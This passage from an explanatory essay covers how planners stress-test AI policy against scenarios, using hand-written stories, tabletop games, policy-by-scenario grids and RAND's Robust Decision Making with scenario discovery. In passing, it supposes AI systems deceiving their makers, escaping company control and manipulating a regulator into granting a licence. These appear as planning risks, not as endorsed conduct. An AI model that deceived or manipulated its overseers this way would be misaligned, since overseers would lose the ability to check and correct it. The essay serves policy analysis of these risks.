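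Another fault is a set made up of variants of one story. To check for this, the planner lists the policy each scenario calls for. If two scenarios call for the same policy, the planner can drop one, however different their stories are, and replace it with a scenario that starts from initial conditions missing from the set.

Missing extremes are harder to notice, so the planner can check that the highest and lowest values of each factor both appear somewhere in the set. This check would show that *AI 2027* has no future where progress stalls. Checking pairs of factors would show that the British set never combines the highest capability with good control. The Government Office for Science acknowledges a similar gap. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, but law, regulation or habit could keep a very capable system out of most workplaces.

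Finally, a branch can go out of date before anyone uses the set. The OECD published its scenarios in February 2026, using information up to October 2025. In its stalled scenario, AI can do four-hour software tasks in 2030, but the Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that leading systems could already do 12-hour tasks about half the time by February 2026. The Plateau scenario is also out of date. In it, money for huge data centres is getting hard to find by early 2026, whereas the Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025.

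Progress could still stop later, so the planner should keep the stalled futures. Hobbs and colleagues mention that progress could be rapid until 2027 and then plateau, and both British slowdowns begin after 2028. The planner should move the stall to a later date and then reconsider which laws it would require. A stall in 2028 would leave the world with much more capable systems than a stall in 2025, and foreign intelligence services would have more reason to steal them.

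## Testing a policy by hand, one scenario at a time

A planner who has a set of scenarios can start testing a policy against them with just a pen. The main benefit of this testing is that it exposes faults, which the policy's sponsor can often fix before a vote.

### How to scrutinise a policy

The AI Futures Project keeps asking two questions: what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium? By equilibrium, the group means that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. A planner can turn these questions into a procedure:

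1. Write the scenario without the policy, through to its ending.
2. Go back and insert the policy. Say who carries it out, with what powers and from what date.
3. Ask what happens next, and keep asking until the story reaches the problem the policy is meant to solve.
4. At each step, go through the actors and ask whether any of them could do better for themselves. If one could, let them do it, or write down why they don't.
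5. Compare the new ending with the old one.
6. Change one assumption and repeat.

The licensing law from the earlier example comes into force in January 2029. The leading company anticipates this and starts its biggest training run in December 2028, so the sponsor extends the law to runs already under way. The company then applies for a licence, but the regulator has no test for whether the new system is deceiving its makers, so it must either refuse every application or take the company's word. The sponsor adds a budget for developing tests, which now look more urgent than the licences, and realises that this work has to start well before the law takes effect.

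For step 6, the AI Futures Project suggests questions such as what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, if a company's chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AI took longer to develop and China had time to build its own chip supply chain. Each of these changes could make a different part of a plan fail. For example, the licensing law relies on companies to apply for licences, and a would-be dictator might not. Changing one assumption at a time shows which one caused the failure.

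The Government Office for Science lists three kinds of shock that can help a planner find assumptions to change. A policy that everyone expects to work may fail, a trend may stop, or something unexpected may happen. One example it gives of an unexpected event is the whole industry supporting safety standards. Planners should include pleasant surprises like this one, because they can make a policy unnecessary.

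Step 4 is harder than it looks, because people don't always follow their interests. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objects that leaders such as Donald Trump often act from ego or whim, and argues that a public insult from Xi Jinping could shift American AI policy massively without changing either country's incentives. In a footnote, the group accepts that actors may fail to serve their interests, for example through ignorance, but asks the writer to make the reason explicit, which is a workable rule. If a treaty survives only when both leaders stay calm, the planner should state that condition, then write a version in which one of them loses his temper.

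### What scrutiny exposes

Some proposals turn out to have very little content. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a call for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI", whose author may be unable to say what this would involve. The aim of beating China to AGI can be just as empty. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. Someone who only wants to "win the race" hasn't chosen between these very different policies.

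A policy can also work as intended but miss the main problem. The AI Futures Project imagines that Congress passes a law in 2026 making AI companies strictly liable for harm, so they have to pay even if they weren't careless. It then tests the law at the point in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which is making its research 50 times as fast. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of the system, and if it stops, it gives up its lead over its Chinese competitor. The law may have kept some risky products off the market earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma.

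Supporters of liability law have two good replies, and the AI Futures Project accepts both. They may think the main danger comes from criminals misusing AI, in which case courts will still be able to make the company pay. Or they may see liability as one part of a larger package. For such partial measures, the group suggests finding a scenario in which the measure matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the most plausible story to reach it. This is fairer to liability law than the original test, which used a future the group had written itself, because critics can choose scenarios that suit their case just as easily as sponsors can.

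The case for retraining people whose jobs AI takes over relies on an analogy with earlier technologies, which moved workers into new kinds of jobs. The AI Futures Project considers what happens once AI can do all knowledge work, and concludes that reskilling is a bad proposal. Office workers might move into manual jobs, or jobs where customers want a human, but there may be too few of these, and AI researchers may soon solve robotics and automate the manual jobs as well. In the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario, governments launch retraining programmes in 2028, then realise that AI might be able to do many of the new jobs within a year.

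Reskilling looks more useful in other scenarios. In the Government Office for Science's take-off scenario, half the people AI replaces find new work, although many of them earn less. In its Augmented Growth scenario, labour markets adapt and employers create many new roles. Reskilling could help some people in the first scenario and many more in the second. The group's verdict therefore holds for full automation but not for AI in general.

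The AI Futures Project says that writing out a scenario also changed its own current policy priorities. In the scenario, it wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. It then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist, so it added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story.

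In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Arms race scenario, the two countries agree during a nuclear stand-off over Taiwan to pause some military AI programmes before verification is in place. Each knows where the other's major data centres are but suspects there are hidden ones, and nobody has an independently verified register of AI chips. Third-party auditors move into the known sites, aided by cameras and satellite images. But new training methods make forbidden work look like ordinary consumer use, so governments impose sweeping restrictions on commercial AI. A planner who had thought only about finding data centres would learn that inspectors must also be able to tell what the chips are doing.

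### What scrutiny costs

Besides anchoring, the AI Futures Project acknowledges several other drawbacks of scenarios. Readers may argue over details that don't matter, though footnotes and supplements can help. A long scenario also takes longer to read than a list of principles, so a busy policymaker needs a short list as well.

A writer can also become surer of a plan without filling its gaps, and this illusory confidence is a more serious drawback. The group thinks some of it is unavoidable. It argues that outside reviewers can find the remaining gaps and that scrutiny still reduces confusion more than abstract argument does, though it gives no evidence for that comparison. Its worry is reasonable, because a sponsor who has just written a story in which their policy succeeds is in much the same position as the baseball fans who explained an Expos victory in Hirt and Markman's experiment.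 The sponsor should ask a colleague to write the most plausible story in which the policy fails, before anyone rates it.

### Letting other people make the moves

A sponsor who writes a scenario alone has to invent every actor's moves, and can easily invent ones that suit the policy. In a tabletop exercise, other people choose those moves, each pursuing the goals of the actor they play. The AI Futures Project says its exercises are useful partly because the resulting scenarios are roughly in equilibrium. It draws a parallel with war planning, where a general who proposes an invasion should say which force lands where and how the plan deals with the expected counterattack.

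To test the pause, one person could play the American president, another the Chinese leadership, a third the head of an AI company and a fourth the chief inspector. The organiser hands out the treaty and announces that it is March 2028. The Chinese player keeps a small hidden data centre as insurance. The company head lobbies for an exemption for medical research and then moves most of the company's work under it. The inspector asks to see a military site, and both governments refuse. After each move, the organiser notes which clause the player exploited, and the sponsor rewrites those clauses before the next game.

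One game is still one scenario. The sponsor should close any serious loophole the players find, but if they find none, other players still might. Players also know that nobody will die if they start a war, and few of them know how officials in Beijing make decisions. Running the same opening again with new players helps to show which moves follow from the situation and which reflect one player's temperament.

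### Recording the results in a grid

After several rounds, the planner can put the results in a grid, with a row for each policy and a column for each scenario. Each cell compares the scenario with the policy to the same scenario without it. Without that comparison, the planner might blame a policy for a disaster that would have happened anyway, or credit it for a boom. Here is how an invented planner might fill in a small grid:

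| Policy | AI progress stalls in 2028 | AI can do nearly all desk work by 2030, and people control it | A company loses control of its AI in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining programme | Helps, because most of the new jobs last | Helps a little, until AI can do the new jobs too | Makes no difference |
| Liability law | Helps, because victims can sue | Helps, because companies sell safer products | Makes no difference, because the disaster comes before any lawsuit |
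| US–China pause from 2028, with inspections | Costs a little, because there is not much to pause | Does harm, by delaying a useful and safe technology | Helps a great deal, if the inspections work |

Each row shows the scenarios in which a policy fails. Reading down a column shows whether any policy prepares for that scenario. A government that adopted both the retraining programme and the liability law would still be unprepared for the scenario in the last column. The reasons matter as much as the verdicts, because a colleague can dispute "because most of the new jobs last" more easily than "helps" alone.

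All three policies help in at least one scenario, so each passes the AI Futures Project's test, which is only a minimum requirement. The group considers it a big red flag if a sponsor can't write any plausible scenario in which the policy solves the hard problems. Being able to write one is much weaker evidence that the policy is good. If a weak policy would succeed in only a fifth of plausible futures, a sponsor who writes five scenarios at random and publishes the most flattering one has a 67 percent chance of showing a success.

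### A larger grid for AI crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid whose 65 rows are capabilities a government might need in a crisis, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. Its 28 columns are scenarios in which people lose control of AI, a small group uses it to gain power, or someone uses it for a biological attack or cyberattack.

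For each cell, the team asked whether the scenario created a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales, at the first moment in the scenario when a well-meaning government would know it should act, agree to act and be able to reach its target. Fixing that moment makes the "what happens next" question precise enough for different raters to answer it in the same way.

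Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they say they consider the ranking tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of the five rules they used to rank capabilities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32 percent, more than any other capability. A government that funded only the capabilities that help most often could therefore neglect those it needs most in a few severe crises.

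The pilot also points to a weakness in testing policies one at a time. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one were missing. A government that had built 11 of the 12 might get almost nothing for its money, even though each looked valuable in its own row. A planner should therefore give packages of policies their own rows.

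Mengesha and colleagues also compared their scenarios with the five futures from the Government Office for Science. They found that every scenario could occur in at least two of the five, and concluded in a caption that the capabilities are therefore "no-regret" under the government's own uncertainty. That doesn't follow, because a capability useful only in a crisis that can happen in just two of the futures would be wasted in the other three. They are more careful elsewhere, acknowledging that their scenarios fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, the quieter of the two slowdowns.

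### What the exercises recommend

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* gives the longest list of measures. It follows a one-day workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI stalls, and in another it stops just short of human level. In the third, people control several rival superintelligences, in the fourth they control a single one, and in the fifth they lose control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota class a measure as "no regrets" if it would probably help in most or all futures, and as a "necessary bet" if it mainly prevents the worst outcome of one future.

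In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concentrate on helping governments find out what is happening. They recommend independent testing of AI systems, outside checks on influential forecasting models, and monitoring more frequent than once a year. They also want AI companies to track how much of their own research AI is doing, and governments to decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while RAND's researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

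The table groups the main measures by the futures in which they should help, going by the exercises' own reasoning.

| Measure | Recommended by | Futures in which it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation and shared reliability standards | Sarma and colleagues; Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Most |
| Monitoring of AI progress and incidents | Sarma and colleagues; Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Most |
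| Crisis coordination within and between governments | Cass-Beggs and da Mota; Mengesha and colleagues | Most |
| Research on AI safety | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Most |
| Stronger cyber defences | Cass-Beggs and da Mota; Centre for Future Generations | All, including a stall |
| Removing rules that slow the adoption of AI | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | AI stalls |
| International limits on how much work and decision-making AI takes over | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | AI stops just short of human level |
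| Agreements on how countries use superintelligence | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Several rival superintelligences, under human control |
| Antitrust measures to prevent a monopoly | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | One superintelligence, under human control |
| Emergency shutdown systems and the ability to stop superintelligence being built | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Superintelligence outside human control |

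Most of the measures that recur across scenarios help a government notice a problem or limit the damage, while those that suit only one scenario mostly try to steer how companies and countries build or use AI. This makes sense because information about AI is useful whether progress is fast or slow, whereas a rule that speeds up adoption could be valuable if progress stalls and dangerous in other scenarios.

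Some measures on the "no regrets" list look doubtful. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include retraining for displaced workers, but their superintelligence scenarios allow for AI to take over all human work. Income support, which they also list, would still help there if the government could fund it. They also include the widespread adoption of reliable AI. Yet they warn that even AIs that do what each user wants could together push people out of economic and political decisions, and for one scenario they suggest possible limits on adoption. Writing both measures into that scenario would have exposed the conflict.

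The authors also suggest that governments may need to carry out both lists as soon as possible, because the stakes are so high and the costs "relatively modest" by comparison. This is reasonable for emergency planning, which is compatible with any other policy, but it doesn't work for measures that conflict. A government can't remove barriers to adoption and also limit adoption in the same sectors. Antitrust action guards against a single company or country controlling the only superintelligence, but the authors say it also tends to increase the number of leading developers. That could bring about the scenario they associate with catastrophic war.

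### How much testing lies behind the recommendations

Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and describe the "no regrets" measures as likely to be useful. Their summary puts each measure in a category but doesn't give its result in each scenario, so readers can't see whether a measure helps a great deal in four scenarios or slightly in two. In the summary, they assert robustness without showing it, though they had informed opinions from the workshop to draw on.

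Sarma and colleagues rely on a more general claim, that preparing for harder scenarios often yields tools that also work in easier ones. In their summary, they say experience suggests this, but they report no test of it. The claim is plausible for monitoring and emergency planning but less so for a pause, which could help greatly in a dangerous future and do harm in a safe one. They also say that investment in innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines, which is another assertion that a policy is robust across scenarios.

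The Centre for Future Generations says policymakers can stress-test policies against its scenarios to find resilient ones, but it leaves that testing to them. The Centre itself uses the scenarios to identify where societies need more resilience, including in cybersecurity and public institutions. Some of its scenarios do show how a policy might fare. In one ending of Plateau, the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of very large models, but only after uncensored versions of one are circulating online and hackers are using them. This is good evidence that such a ban could come too late, but it doesn't show how an earlier ban would do in futures where open models cause little harm.

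In the Government Office for Science's stress-testing method, officials try a policy in all five scenarios and ask where it fails, who gains or loses, and what they would have to start, stop or adapt now. The office does not prescribe policies, and its list of common findings describes features the scenarios share, such as uneven adoption of AI, rather than policies that passed. A feature can recur because it is likely in the real world or because the same team built it into every scenario.

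Its one worked example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which wanted to find actions that would work in several futures. The department chose three of the five scenarios, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether they were credible and what risks they posed. The Government Office for Science describes this process but doesn't say which policies passed. The department assumed AI would be highly capable and left out both slowdown scenarios, arguing that the important question was how the health system would use such AI. The exercise therefore can't show how a hospital plan that relied on AI progress would fare if that progress slowed.

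Of the five exercises, only the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues reports results from rating individual measures scenario by scenario. This is a weak test because the team rated its own list of measures and covered a fifth of it.

Agreement between the exercises adds less support than it might seem to. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite *AI 2027* and the scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations and the OECD, so their work is not independent of them. The language models that drafted the RAND report were probably trained on much of the same literature.

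The results of even a carefully completed grid depend on which scenarios it includes. Three of the five Canadian scenarios involve superintelligence, because the set was deliberately chosen to favour extreme futures that governments tend to neglect. A measure that is useful only against superintelligence would therefore help in most of the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues give an older example from the United States, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards counterterrorism. They did not weight their own scenarios, and they admit that the mix of scenarios then acts as hidden weights.

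Adding scenarios can correct an unbalanced set, but somebody has to rate them. The full grid for AI crises would have 1,820 cells to rate, not counting checks by a second person. The team says it covered only 13 capabilities because it was short of person-hours. It has tried using language models as raters, but says someone must first check their ratings against experts' judgement.

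## Testing a policy by computer across thousands of futures

A computer can fill in a grid of policies and scenarios in minutes, even one with thousands of columns, but someone must first write a model that calculates each policy's outcome under each set of assumptions. Robust Decision Making (RDM), developed at RAND, is a common method for this kind of testing. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as running the analysis backward. Analysts start with a policy and look for the assumptions under which it fails, rather than agreeing on a forecast and then picking the policy that suits it.

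### How the method works

The decision-makers and analysts first agree on four things: the uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, the policy levers available to them, the relationships that link both to outcomes, and the measures of success. For the licensing law in the earlier example, the uncertainties would include how hard alignment is and when a company will first be able to train a dangerous system. The levers would include the law's starting date and the amount of computing power above which a company needs a licence. The law might count as a success if nobody trains a dangerous system that hasn't passed a test, and if harmless systems are delayed by no more than six months. The relationships, which are the hardest part to write, are the rules inside the computer model, such as how many companies would move their training abroad if a licence took a year to obtain.

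Analysts then decide which futures to run. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertainties. Ten uncertainties with five values each have nearly ten million combinations, so analysts usually run a sample, spread widely enough to include combinations that nobody expects. They test every policy in the same futures, so if one policy fails where another succeeds, the difference must come from the policies.

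The result is a large table of successes and failures. Analysts search it for conditions that the failures share, policymakers change the policy to deal with those conditions, and the computer runs everything again. After seeing the results, people may also add a lever or reconsider what counts as success. They stop when the remaining failures seem too unlikely to worry about or too expensive to prevent, which they have to judge for themselves.

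### How it differs from a Monte Carlo forecast

A Monte Carlo forecast also runs a model thousands of times. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, draws values from it at random, and treats the share of runs with a given result as the probability of that result. The *AI 2027* team's forecasting model works this way, and it gave a very low probability to the speed-up that METR's findings later suggested. An RDM analyst with the same model would have included many runs with a speed-up of that size, however unlikely it seemed, and checked which policies failed in them.

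The share of runs in which a policy fails in an RDM analysis isn't a probability, because it depends on the range of futures the analyst chooses. Suppose a law fails whenever a dangerous system arrives within two years, and the analyst spreads the runs evenly over arrival times from one to five years. The law fails in 25 percent of the runs. If a colleague extends the range to nine years, the law fails in 12.5 percent of them, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

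An analysis can use random sampling without being a forecast. RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* uses Monte Carlo simulations of 2025 to 2045 to compare a world of AI agents that do tasks at least as well as people with a world of narrower tools. It warns readers not to interpret either scenario as a prediction.

### Finding the conditions in which a policy fails

Reading hundreds of failed runs one at a time would take days and might not reveal what they have in common. In scenario discovery, a search algorithm looks for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share, and those conditions become the scenario. The scenarios therefore come from the test results, whereas a planner working by hand has to write them before testing anything. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied the idea to water management in California,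 using statistical analysis of many model runs to find the scenarios that mattered most to the choices at hand.

One widely used algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM). It starts with a "box" (a range of values for each input) that contains every run. At each step it peels a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box. A slice might be the tenth of the runs in which the dangerous system arrives latest. The peeling continues until the box contains almost only failures or is too small to be useful. The method is called "patient" because it removes so little at a time, whereas a search that halved the box at every step could throw away a cluster of failures early on.

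Two measures show how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it. Density is the share of the runs inside it that are failures. Here is an invented example in which the licensing law, as first drafted, goes through 1,000 runs and fails in 200:

| Conditions that define the box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
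| A dangerous system arrives before 2031 | 400 | 160 | 80% | 40% |
| It arrives before 2031, and alignment is hard | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| It arrives before 2031, alignment is hard, and a rival is under six months behind | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

The box with two conditions is the most useful. It contains 150 of the 200 failures (75 percent coverage), and 150 of its 180 runs are failures (83 percent density). Outside it, the law fails in only 50 of 820 runs, or about 6 percent. Dropping the condition about alignment would add ten failures to the box, but also 210 runs where the law works. Adding the condition about a rival would remove nearly half the failures in the box.

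The sponsor who tested this law by hand had already noticed that the regulator would have no test for deception ready in time. The computer runs suggest that this problem accounts for most of the failures. Suppose the sponsor now funds work on the test from 2027, and 110 of the 150 failures inside the box disappear. Of the 90 failures left, 50 are outside the box, perhaps because companies moved their training abroad. More money for tests won't prevent those 50, so the next revision has to deal with companies that leave.

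Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, adds a third standard to coverage and density: interpretability, which means having few enough scenarios and conditions for people to understand. An example in EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to a software package for this kind of analysis, shows why this matters. The example follows earlier work by Bryant and Lempert, and 89 of its 882 runs are cases of interest. The first box PRIM finds holds 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100 percent. But its coverage is only 51 percent, and it restricts six inputs. A minister could plan around two conditions, such as "the system comes early and alignment is hard", but would struggle with six.

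Lempert also describes a test of a real transport plan, which the Sacramento area's council of governments adopted in 2016. The plan aimed to improve mobility and equity while cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2035, through targeted investment and more compact growth. Analysts fitted a simple model to the council's own travel demand model and used it to test the plan in many futures. Whether the plan met all its goals depended mainly on how fuel-efficient cars became and how strongly driving responded to economic growth and the cost of driving. The council has little influence over these factors, but knowing about them helps it decide what to monitor and prepare for.

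PRIM is bad at describing failures that depend on the order of two uncertain dates, which matters for AI policy because so much there depends on timing. A box can describe "before 2031" but is bad at describing "before the regulator's test is ready" if both dates are uncertain, because the failures then lie along a diagonal. The algorithm will cover the diagonal with a box that misses many failures or includes many successes. An analyst who suspects this should add the gap between the two dates as an input, so that the search can find the pattern easily.

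The planner considers probabilities last, after learning which ones matter. As with the security law, officials then only have to agree on whether the chance of being in the box is high enough to justify the cost of a fix, which is easier than agreeing on probabilities for every input.

### An application with 1,611 futures

In an early application, researchers at RAND asked whether governments should use subsidies for clean technology as well as a carbon price to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They compared four policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. The tax and subsidy could change over time in response to new information.

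Their model contained many simulated producers choosing among high-, medium- and low-emission ways of generating energy. Producers had imperfect information and learned from their own experience and from others who had already switched. The cost of a technology might or might not fall as more producers adopted it. Standard economic analysis represents these effects badly, but the case for a subsidy depends on them, because early adopters who make a technology cheaper or better understood also help later adopters.

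The model had 30 uncertain inputs. The researchers took a plausible range for each from published estimates and kept only combinations that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. They also ruled out futures in which technologies spread faster than any had in the past. An enormous number of combinations remained, so they used a search algorithm to pick a set of 1,611 futures that was as diverse as possible. Although all of these futures matched the historical record, their projected emissions for the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten.

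Using the tax and the subsidy together was the most robust policy by two measures, the number of futures in which a policy came close to the best available and the size of its worst shortfall. This supports the combined policy better than a single forecast could have, because the result doesn't rely on any one estimate of what clean energy will cost. It still depends on the model's rules about how producers learn and how warming harms the economy. The researchers took the rules about warming from simple relationships in the literature and described them as deeply uncertain.

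### Varying the model itself

Experts sometimes disagree about how the system works as well as about the numbers to put into the model. In a July 2026 preprint, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues tested climate policies across 100 model structures. The structures were every combination of five accounts of future population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two models of what it costs to cut emissions, and five models of how warming damages the economy.

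For each of the 100 structures, they calculated the path of emission cuts that would be best if that structure were true. They then tested each of these 100 policies in all 100 structures, which gave 10,000 results. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the structure that turns out to be true. They chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

The chosen policy reaches net zero emissions in 2050. About 80 percent of the candidates get there later, and 30 percent get there only after 2100. Under the chosen policy, expected peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the candidates, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as much as 5°C. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that does best on average if every structure is equally likely. It reaches net zero nearly thirty years later than the most robust one.

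The robust policy is strict because emitting too much carbon leads to much more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much led to about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The worst cases came from the damage model in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Grouping the results by component showed that the damage models and the accounts of future growth and emissions caused most of the regret. This served the same purpose as PRIM, which the study didn't use.

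The model structures vary much less on the cost of cutting emissions than elsewhere in the study. Both cost models come from the same parent model and differ only in whether the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits after 2050 or after 2100. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the analysis. If cutting emissions quickly could be far more expensive than either model allows, a strict policy could cause large regrets that the study could not detect.

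The list of candidate policies also affects the result. The study reports that choosing the policy with the lowest average regret also gives net zero in 2050, and cites this as a sign that the result doesn't depend much on how one measures regret. But a policy's average regret is the average result of the best policies minus its own average result, and the first figure is the same for every policy. With equal weights, the policy with the lowest average regret must therefore also have the best average result. By the study's formulas, a greater aversion to regret can't explain the gap of nearly thirty years between the policies it chose on these two measures. The likely explanation is that the slower policy was not among the 100 candidates, each of which was the best policy for a single structure. A compromise that isn't the best policy for any structure might also have a lower maximum regret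 than all 100.

The strict policy may still be right, and the asymmetry in regret is a good reason for caution. But it is "most robust" only relative to the policies and models that were compared. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of such climate-economy models, concludes that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a robust and unique solution.

### Attempts to apply the method to AI

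Supporters of RDM have proposed using it for AI governance. One idea is an open-source model that think tanks could adapt to test their plans against tens of thousands of futures and learn which combinations of conditions would make a plan fail. The model might vary whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, whether the chip factories there survive, how many chips the United States has stockpiled, and whether the Dutch government agrees to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

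The proposal is a sketch, with no model or results. Its supporters acknowledge that if think tanks all adapted the same model, whatever it left out could catch them all unprepared. Think tanks that plan separately tend to make different mistakes, so some may be ready for a shock that surprises the others.

At least one completed study has applied this method to AI policy, though it deals with the economy, not safety. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of futures. Its model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people do, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out. The futures differ in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how far the tasks in production depend on each other. Sytsma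 judged each package by growth in income and inequality, regret, and how often it achieved the desired result.

All of the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether governments should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. To at least maintain historical growth while managing inequality, Sytsma suggests that governments strongly encourage vertical automation and moderately restrain horizontal automation. Very fast growth was possible in far fewer futures and required more specific policies, even for a government willing to accept more inequality.

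This is what a policymaker would want from RDM, because it identifies one measure that holds up throughout and the two facts that determine how the others perform. The report defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes across scenarios, but the figure is the share of the futures Sytsma chose to run in which those outcomes were achieved. It would be a real-world probability only if he had sampled the futures according to how likely they are.

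A planner worried about losing control of AI should be even more careful. The study measures growth and inequality, so a policy package could score well even if it led to catastrophe in some other way. Once AI systems do much of a company's AI research, improving those systems looks like vertical automation. An incentive that is "highly robust" for the economy could then speed up the AI development that a safety regulator wants to slow down.

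### What the model leaves out

The same problem affects any attempt to test AI safety policy by computer. The search can only find failures that the model can produce, and nobody has an accepted model that links a licensing law or a treaty to the chance that people lose control of AI. The researchers who studied carbon taxes could require their model to reproduce fifty years of data on growth and energy. Rennels and colleagues could choose from published models of climate damage that other economists had spent years criticising. There is no comparable record of how companies behave when they are close to building a system that outdoes humans at everything.

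Someone modelling AI policy therefore has to guess at relationships as well as numbers. If the model assumes that strict licensing pushes a fifth of AI training abroad, that guess affects every run, so running the model 10,000 times doesn't test it. Varying the share from zero to 80 percent would help. But an analyst can't vary a relationship that nobody thought of, such as a company using its own AI to persuade the regulator to grant the licence.

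Supporters of RDM reply that such a model doesn't have to predict anything. Lempert distinguishes consolidative models from exploratory ones. A consolidative model combines everything known about a system and, once validated, can stand in for it. Analysts use an exploratory model to see what follows from different assumptions, without favouring any of them. This can help them form hypotheses, find special cases and identify what many futures have in common.

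The distinction goes back to an argument at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of combat. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to get there, and everyone knew what forces each side had. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war while the fleet was at sea. The modellers refused, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if the model's predictions couldn't be trusted. RDM's supporters now answer that this was the wrong question, because a simulation that couldn't predict the winner might still have helped the British choose which ships to bring.

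This answer is convincing when a model shows a policy failing, but much less so when it shows one succeeding. If one run shows companies rushing to finish their training before the licensing law takes effect, the sponsor can read the sequence of events, decide whether it makes sense, and fix the law, even if the model is wrong about many other things. But the claim that a policy works in 95 percent of futures is about the whole set and depends on the set including the futures that matter, which nobody can check by reading a few runs.

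Using several models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues for using more than one model and involving the people affected, partly because reliance on predictions can undermine trust. His earlier talk uses the example of an imaginary town beside a clean lake, where new development would bring both income and pollution. Analysts find good policies for each of three groups with different worldviews, check how the other two groups would view those policies, and search for compromises that all three could accept.

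To test an AI policy this way, analysts might use one model written by people who expect AI research to accelerate itself and another by people who expect shortages of data and computing power to slow it down. A policy that failed badly in either model would need more work. Even if it passed in both, it could still fail for a reason neither group had considered, so someone outside both groups should try to write a scenario in which it fails.

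Until better models exist, the method suits narrow questions more than broad ones. An analyst can use it to study whether a regulator's test will be ready before a dangerous system arrives, because the answer depends on a few dates and delays that the analyst can put in a spreadsheet and vary in an afternoon. Predicting whether a treaty would prevent a catastrophe is harder, since it requires knowing how two governments and several companies would behave in a situation none of them has faced. A planner will probably learn more about that from a tabletop exercise than from 10,000 runs of a model built on guesses.

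## Choosing a measure of robustness

A tabletop exercise or a computer run gives planners a grid of results, with a row for each policy. One planner may want the best average result, while another may want to avoid the worst one. To choose a policy, they need a decision rule for judging each policy by its row of results. They should agree on the rule before they see the results, because afterwards each will be tempted to argue for the rule that favours their preferred policy.

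### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose a government is comparing four policies in three futures. Invented scores from 0 to 100 rate how well the country does under each policy in each future.

| Policy | Fast AI progress | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency controls on AI companies | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| B: new institutions, built up over many years | 10 | 50 | 95 |
| C: some of each | 55 | 60 | 60 |
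| D: basic measures, such as better cyber defences | 56 | 56 | 56 |

In the formulas below, u(x, s) is the score of policy x in future s, and p(s) is the probability of that future.

**Expected value** is the average score, weighted by probability. The planner multiplies each score by the probability of its future, adds up the results, and picks the policy with the highest total:

EV(x) = sum over all s of p(s) × u(x, s)

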